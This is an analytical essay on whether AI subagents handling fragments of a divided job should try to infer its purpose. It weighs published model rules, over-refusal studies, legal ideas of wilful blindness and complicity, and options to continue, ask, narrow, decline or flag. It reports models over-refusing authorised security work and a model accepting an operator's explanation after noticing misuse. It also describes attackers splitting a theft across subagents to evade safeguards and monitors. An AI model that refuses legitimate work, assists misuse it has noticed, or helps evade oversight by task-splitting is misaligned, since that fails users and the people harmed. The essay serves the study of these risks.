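People also had different motives from model instances. Hansard was paid well, supported the war and had reasons to fear asking questions, so her silence doesn't show that the clues were missing. A model instance doesn't risk losing its job or going to prison if it asks what a task is for, but it may still continue without asking because of how its developer trained it or because the harness gives it nobody to ask.

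Replacing a person was also slow. Hansard's security clearance took three to four weeks, and managers who dismissed an inquisitive operator had to train another. A harness can start a new instance within seconds of a refusal, which makes compartments much easier to maintain with models than with people.

However, the organiser has less control over the records. Wood learned the secret only because Sherburne was willing to risk prison. With a commercial model, the provider receives the fragments even if no instance objects.

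## Whether a model should try to work out the larger goal

Patricia Hansard worked at Oak Ridge without asking what the plant made, and few people would blame her. Developers could likewise let their models do tasks without asking what they are for, or they could train them to look for the purpose of a job before doing part of it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules relevant to this choice, but the rules leave much of it to the model's judgment.

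### What the published rules ask of a model

Claude often gets instructions without a reason. Under its January 2026 constitution, it should follow an operator's unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, and give less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm grows. Since Claude usually can't verify who is asking, the constitution suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that works best for the whole group. This means declining some very dangerous requests even if only one sender in a million is malicious, while helping with some low-risk requests even if most senders mean harm.

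Claude can judge that sorting a server list is harmless without deciding what any one sender wants. Askell and Carlsmith also list "assuming bad intent on thin evidence" among the ways Claude can be too cautious. Their absolute ban on harmful cyber operations covers only flagrant cases, in which Claude knows it is taking part in such an operation or thinks it quite likely, so a fragment that hides its purpose well would not trigger the ban. Anthropic may also give Claude separate guidelines on subjects such as cybersecurity requests, and those guidelines take priority over general helpfulness.

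OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised on 29 October 2026, starts from the user's intentions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. A new part of the Spec covers context, such as earlier conversations, files and tool results. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, it should state its assumption or ask. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent that automatically pays bills stops to ask because the bank details on one have changed.

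The agent in that example can ask about a specific fact without working out what anyone is planning. The retailer's fragments often contain no such fact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they teach little about difficult cases.

Mowshowitz also quotes a warning in the Spec about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The warning concerns paternalism, for example over whether to send an angry email, so it doesn't mean a model should ignore signs of theft. Under the Spec, models should also account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), but nobody could foresee a theft from a server list alone.

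Neither company gives its models a way to verify a claim of permission. Askell and Carlsmith let a stated reason count for or against a request. For instance, Claude may tell someone who is probably a doctor more about maximum doses, while remembering that people sometimes pose as doctors. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) prohibits hacking unless the applicable instructions explicitly authorise it. But those instructions come from the developer or the user, who could be the thief in the retailer's case.

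The 2026 version requires "explicit and specific permission" for side effects that harm other people more than social norms accept, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). OpenAI also changed this rule from one that nobody can override to one that users can override. The rule therefore gives the retailer little protection when the user is the thief, although the Spec's separate limits on harmful requests still apply.

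Anthropic's text is more detailed about instructions from other agents. Another AI agent can be Claude's user or operator, because those roles depend on position in the conversation. If an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved. Authority can't grow as it passes down a chain of agents. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, an agent that delegates work is responsible for keeping its subagents within the scope the user agreed to. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 version adds a rule against delegating to get around a restriction.

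These rules cover how an agent should hand out work and treat an approval it receives second-hand, but not how much of the whole job a subagent has to understand before it starts.

Both texts also describe aims, which models don't always meet. In March 2026, OpenAI measured how often its models complied with the Spec then in force. The rates ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%.

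### The case for looking

A model reads tool results as they arrive. Suppose the settings file in the retailer's case contains a note naming a different security firm as the retailer's only approved tester. The model that opens the file can stop before the next step, while an investigator might not read the note for days.

A monitor that checks each call before the harness can act on the reply could stop the work as quickly as the model could, and a provider can adjust a monitor without retraining the model. In a divided job, the evidence that reveals the purpose may come too late for either the monitor or the model, as it does in the retailer's report. To stop the theft earlier, a model would have to act on little evidence.

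Sometimes the model is the only safeguard, because its provider keeps few records or because someone runs it on their own machine. But people who control a model can remove its safety training, as the BOSSAI operator's substitutes showed, so a trained duty to work out the larger goal is easiest to remove where nobody is monitoring. The case for that duty is stronger for commercial models whose providers keep few records, because an attacker can't retrain them.

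Looking for the purpose can also lead a model to help more. A model that finds a list of permitted hosts, like the one in the bug-bounty workspace, can work confidently within those limits, whereas it might otherwise refuse to work on a live system.

### The case for leaving it to others

Models already refuse a good deal of legitimate security work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied authorised defensive tasks that are worded like attacks. Models refused 43.8% of system hardening tasks, which involve closing weak points before an intruder finds them, and 34.3% of malware analysis tasks. These were the two highest refusal rates, so the average across all tasks was lower.

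Models more often refused users who explicitly said they had authority. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models interpret a justification as a sign of an adversary. If defenders mostly added such statements to their riskiest requests, the risk of those requests would explain part of the increase. Either way, when a model treats a true statement of authority as grounds for suspicion, a tester who explains is more likely to be refused.

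The study also notes that an autonomous defensive agent, unlike a person, may be unable to rephrase or retry a refused request. If a refusal stops such an agent partway through hardening the retailer's servers, the remaining weak points stay open.

Campbell and colleagues blame over-refusal on models' reliance on similarity to harmful text, and they want models to analyse intent more. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) also criticises over-refusal but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that decisions should be based on a request's technical content instead of its stated purpose. The framework would use five considerations: how much the answer contributes to an attack, how much damage the attack could do, how technically complex the work is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users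 ask for it.

Under this scheme, a request to review a configuration would probably pass easily, since defenders often make such requests. Checking a batch of logins contributes more directly to an intrusion, so an organisation might set a stricter limit on it. The tester and the thief would get the same answer, which is fair to the tester and removes the thief's incentive to lie. But a harmless piece of a harmful job would still score as harmless, because the scheme scores each piece on its own.

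Asking about purpose also reduces privacy. A tester's contract may forbid naming the client, and many people have good reasons to keep a project to themselves. The 2026 Model Spec requires what OpenAI calls contextual integrity, meaning that information suitable in one setting may not belong in another. In KIberblick's example, a user who once told the model about her pregnancy later asks it for a message to colleagues, and the message must not reveal the pregnancy. A model that collected clues about its users' aims and shared them with other agents could easily break that rule.

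The privacy objection is weaker when a model draws inferences without recording or sharing them. A model that notices a warning sign in a file it has already opened has disclosed nothing, so most of the loss of privacy comes from asking questions, keeping notes and sending flags.

Developers have another reason to be cautious about models that judge their users' aims. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if OpenAI trained its models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a serious objection to models that enforce contested values, but it matters less for the theft of customer data, which almost nobody defends.

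A provider also sees much more than the model gets in any single call, which is probably the best reason not to expect too much of the model. But the provider has to deal with delay, deleted records and a great many false alarms.

### Guesses that err towards innocence

A model that looks for a hidden purpose may invent an innocent one just as easily as it finds a sinister one, a possibility the debate often overlooks. The model that helped with the bulk-mail system first recognised that the shoppers' addresses were suspicious, then dismissed the names as an internal team's labels.

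Part of the reason is that most jobs are honest, so the most likely explanation for a set of fragments is nearly always an honest job. In the earlier example with maintenance, tests and thefts, six fragments made an authorised test by far the most likely explanation and left about a 1% chance of theft. A model that gave only its best guess would answer "authorised test" every time and miss every theft. To do better, it would have to keep the 1% chance in mind and weigh it against the damage a theft would do.

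OpenAI's 2025 version has a similar effect because it tells models to interpret ambiguous requests with positive intent. That is a good default for OpenAI's own example, a question about starting a tobacco company. But in a long agent run, the model can carry the charitable reading into later steps, where it may treat it as established.

In one experiment by Ding and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm slightly more often when it acted on its own account of the user's aim than when it only read the orchestrator's steps. The difference was only three tasks and may be due to chance, but the result does not support the idea that asking a model to describe the user's aim makes it safer.

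A more promising approach is for the model to identify the fact that would distinguish the innocent explanation from the harmful one. For the login check, that fact is how the person got the account details. The model can then look for the fact or ask for it, without having to guess which explanation is true. OpenAI's rule about keeping statements separate from inferences would help here, provided the model also allows for the possibility that a user's statement is false.

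### When not knowing is an excuse

Criminal law usually excuses an innocent agent, but courts make an exception for people who deliberately avoid learning the truth, which is called wilful blindness. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car across the Mexican border for a stranger who had offered him money. He knew the car had a hidden compartment but didn't look inside. It held 110 pounds of marijuana, and a federal appeals court upheld his conviction.

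The US Supreme Court set out a two-part test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Ignoring a known risk isn't enough. The manufacturer had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying, and the lawyer found no problem. The Court decided that the manufacturer had been willfully blind.

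The lawyer was in much the same position as a subagent with a narrow task, because the client withheld the one fact that would have changed the search and nothing in the request suggested it. A model that sorts the thief's server list meets neither part of the test, because it has no reason to think theft is probable and hasn't avoided finding out.

The bulk-mail model is a harder case because it had already noticed signs of misuse. Accepting the operator's explanation resembles recklessness more than wilful blindness, since the model didn't arrange to stay ignorant. The fraud case is closer to wilful blindness, because the operator saved a note instructing the model in advance not to question their intentions. An honest tester rarely needs to give such an instruction, so a model could reasonably treat the note as a reason to ask about the operator's intentions.

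Courts developed these rules for people, and whether a model believes or intends anything in the legal sense is a separate question. The rules are still useful as a standard for training. They suggest that a model doesn't have to investigate every job, but should ask about a job's purpose when the evidence it already has makes a harmful one likely and asking would settle the matter.

Dennis Thompson's 1980 article on public officials describes a related puzzle about responsibility in groups, the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result, and each can point to someone else. Thompson rejects both blaming only the person at the top and blaming everyone equally. An official who didn't know about a harm may still be responsible if they should have expected harm of that general kind.

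By that standard, the companies that make and run agent systems have a weaker excuse than a model handling a single call. A subagent can't foresee this particular theft, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both published cases of attackers dividing up their work, so they can expect more attacks like this.

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), discusses cases where no single contribution makes a difference. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. The city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed behind, but Kutz holds each crew member accountable because each intended to do part of what the group was doing together.

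In Kutz's account, how much a model helps matters less than whether it knew about the shared plan. A planning model that knows the job is a theft and hands out the pieces takes part in the theft, even if every piece is trivial. A subagent that knows only its fragment doesn't intend to take part in the larger job. This fits a rule that sets the highest standard for the orchestrator, though such a rule gives attackers a reason to keep the plan in a script instead of giving it to a model.

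### Five responses to the same fragment

A model that has doubts can do several things besides refuse. The table lists five responses in the retailer's case and who bears the burden of each.

| Response | Example | Cost if the job is an honest test | Cost if the job is a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Check the logins as asked | None | The retailer and its customers lose data |
| Ask | Request the client's permission and its limits | The tester loses time, or an overnight job stalls | The retailer loses data if the model believes a lie |
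| Do a narrower task | Summarise column headings without opening customer records | The retailer gets a weaker test | The retailer loses less |
| Decline | Refuse to check the logins | The tester loses the help, and weak points may stay open | Another victim may pay if the thief finds a different model |
| Flag | Continue, but alert the provider's monitor | The tester loses privacy, and reviewers lose time | The retailer loses data if the review comes too late |

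A model should continue with the server list under almost any assumptions, because the list does little harm and honest people need it constantly. Whether it should help with the login check depends on how bad the theft would be. If 1% of such requests come from thieves, declining them all is worthwhile only if preventing one theft matters more than helping 99 testers. If half of the refused thieves get the same help elsewhere, preventing one theft has to matter more than helping 198 testers.

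Asking questions works better than refusing everyone, as long as honest and dishonest people tend to answer differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that 990 testers and 10 thieves ask for a login check, and the model asks each for a scope that matches the files it can see. If 90% of the testers and half of the thieves can supply one, declining the rest turns away 99 testers and stops 5 thieves. That is about 20 testers per thief, compared with 99 if the model refused everyone. But if thieves learn to forge a scope as reliably as testers supply a real one, the ratio returns to 99 to 1, and asking only reduces the number of testers and thieves turned away.

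Many subagents also have nobody to ask, or would get an automatic answer from a thief's harness. A subagent in that position can leave the doubtful step undone and put its question in the final report, where an honest orchestrator could resolve it.

A model can reasonably offer to do a narrower version of a task when the fragment it receives involves more data than the job seems to need. A tester who wants to prove that a thief could reach a database can usually do so with a few records, or none. One model in the Talos study made a similar compromise when it agreed to read data but not to change any. This option isn't always available, because some tasks, such as checking whether a login works, can't be done in part.

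A flag shifts the decision to someone who can see more, and it lets an honest test continue. But the model has to send it somewhere appropriate. OpenAI's 2025 version forbids models to act as law enforcers, which includes whistleblowing, while the company runs its own automated monitoring and refers some imminent threats to the police after human review. A note to the provider's monitor fits that arrangement, but an email to the retailer wouldn't. According to 日本時事新聞, the 2026 version tells models to raise concerns through proper channels where these exist. That rule is about human oversight of AI, not customers' crimes.

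An attacker's harness could delete a flag from the model's reply, but not from the copy on the provider's servers. This kind of flag would therefore work with a commercial model even when the attacker controls everything else. The provider would need to keep replies long enough to read them and limit how often models raise flags. If models flagged every login check, reviewers would soon get too many false alarms, as they already do from monitors.

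### Dividing the duty

Requiring a model to establish the purpose of its work on every call would stop many honest jobs. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless pieces, the errors are independent, and one refusal halts the job. An honest job with six pieces would fail about 11% of the time, and one with a hundred pieces would fail about 87% of the time. Refusals also add up across the pieces of a harmful job. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused single pieces, but those refusals stopped about a sixth of DecompBench's divided tasks. Nobody has shown that a model can stop harmful jobs this way without also stopping many honest ones.

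It seems more sensible to give each part of the system a duty that matches what it can know. A planning model has at least a description of the job, so it can ask about permission once, before it assigns any tasks, and include the limits in each task message. A subagent can compare its task with those limits and with the files it opens, and report any conflict. Honest developers can build a harness that delivers the limits automatically, lets subagents ask questions, and stops the job after one refusal until someone has looked at it. The provider can link the separate model calls that belong to the same job.

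Banks have used a similar division for decades. US law requires them to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and to add up smaller ones that they know the same customer made in a day. Splitting deposits to stay under the limit is itself a crime. A bank teller doesn't have to work out why a customer is depositing $4,000, because the bank is responsible for noticing that the customer made the same deposit at three branches. Banks have a large advantage over AI providers, since they must verify who their customers are and can find the total by simple addition.

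Dividing the duty brings back the problem of many hands. The model's developers may relax because a monitor exists, while the monitoring team assumes that the model refuses anything serious. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude that it is not the only safeguard against misuse. This is true and helps prevent excessive caution, but it is safe advice only if somebody checks that the other safeguards work. In later work, Thompson proposed making particular people responsible for an organisation's design, so that someone is accountable for gaps between other people's duties. A provider could do the same by making one team responsible for testing how the model and the monitor together handle divided tasks.

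The division of duties also assumes that the attacker doesn't control most of the parts. It works well when an employee tries to misuse a company's agents, because the company controls the orchestrator and the harness. A thief who writes the harness removes the duties assigned to both, leaving only the subagent's limited view and the provider's records. If the thief also runs the models, the retailer can't rely on either of those and has to depend on its own access controls.
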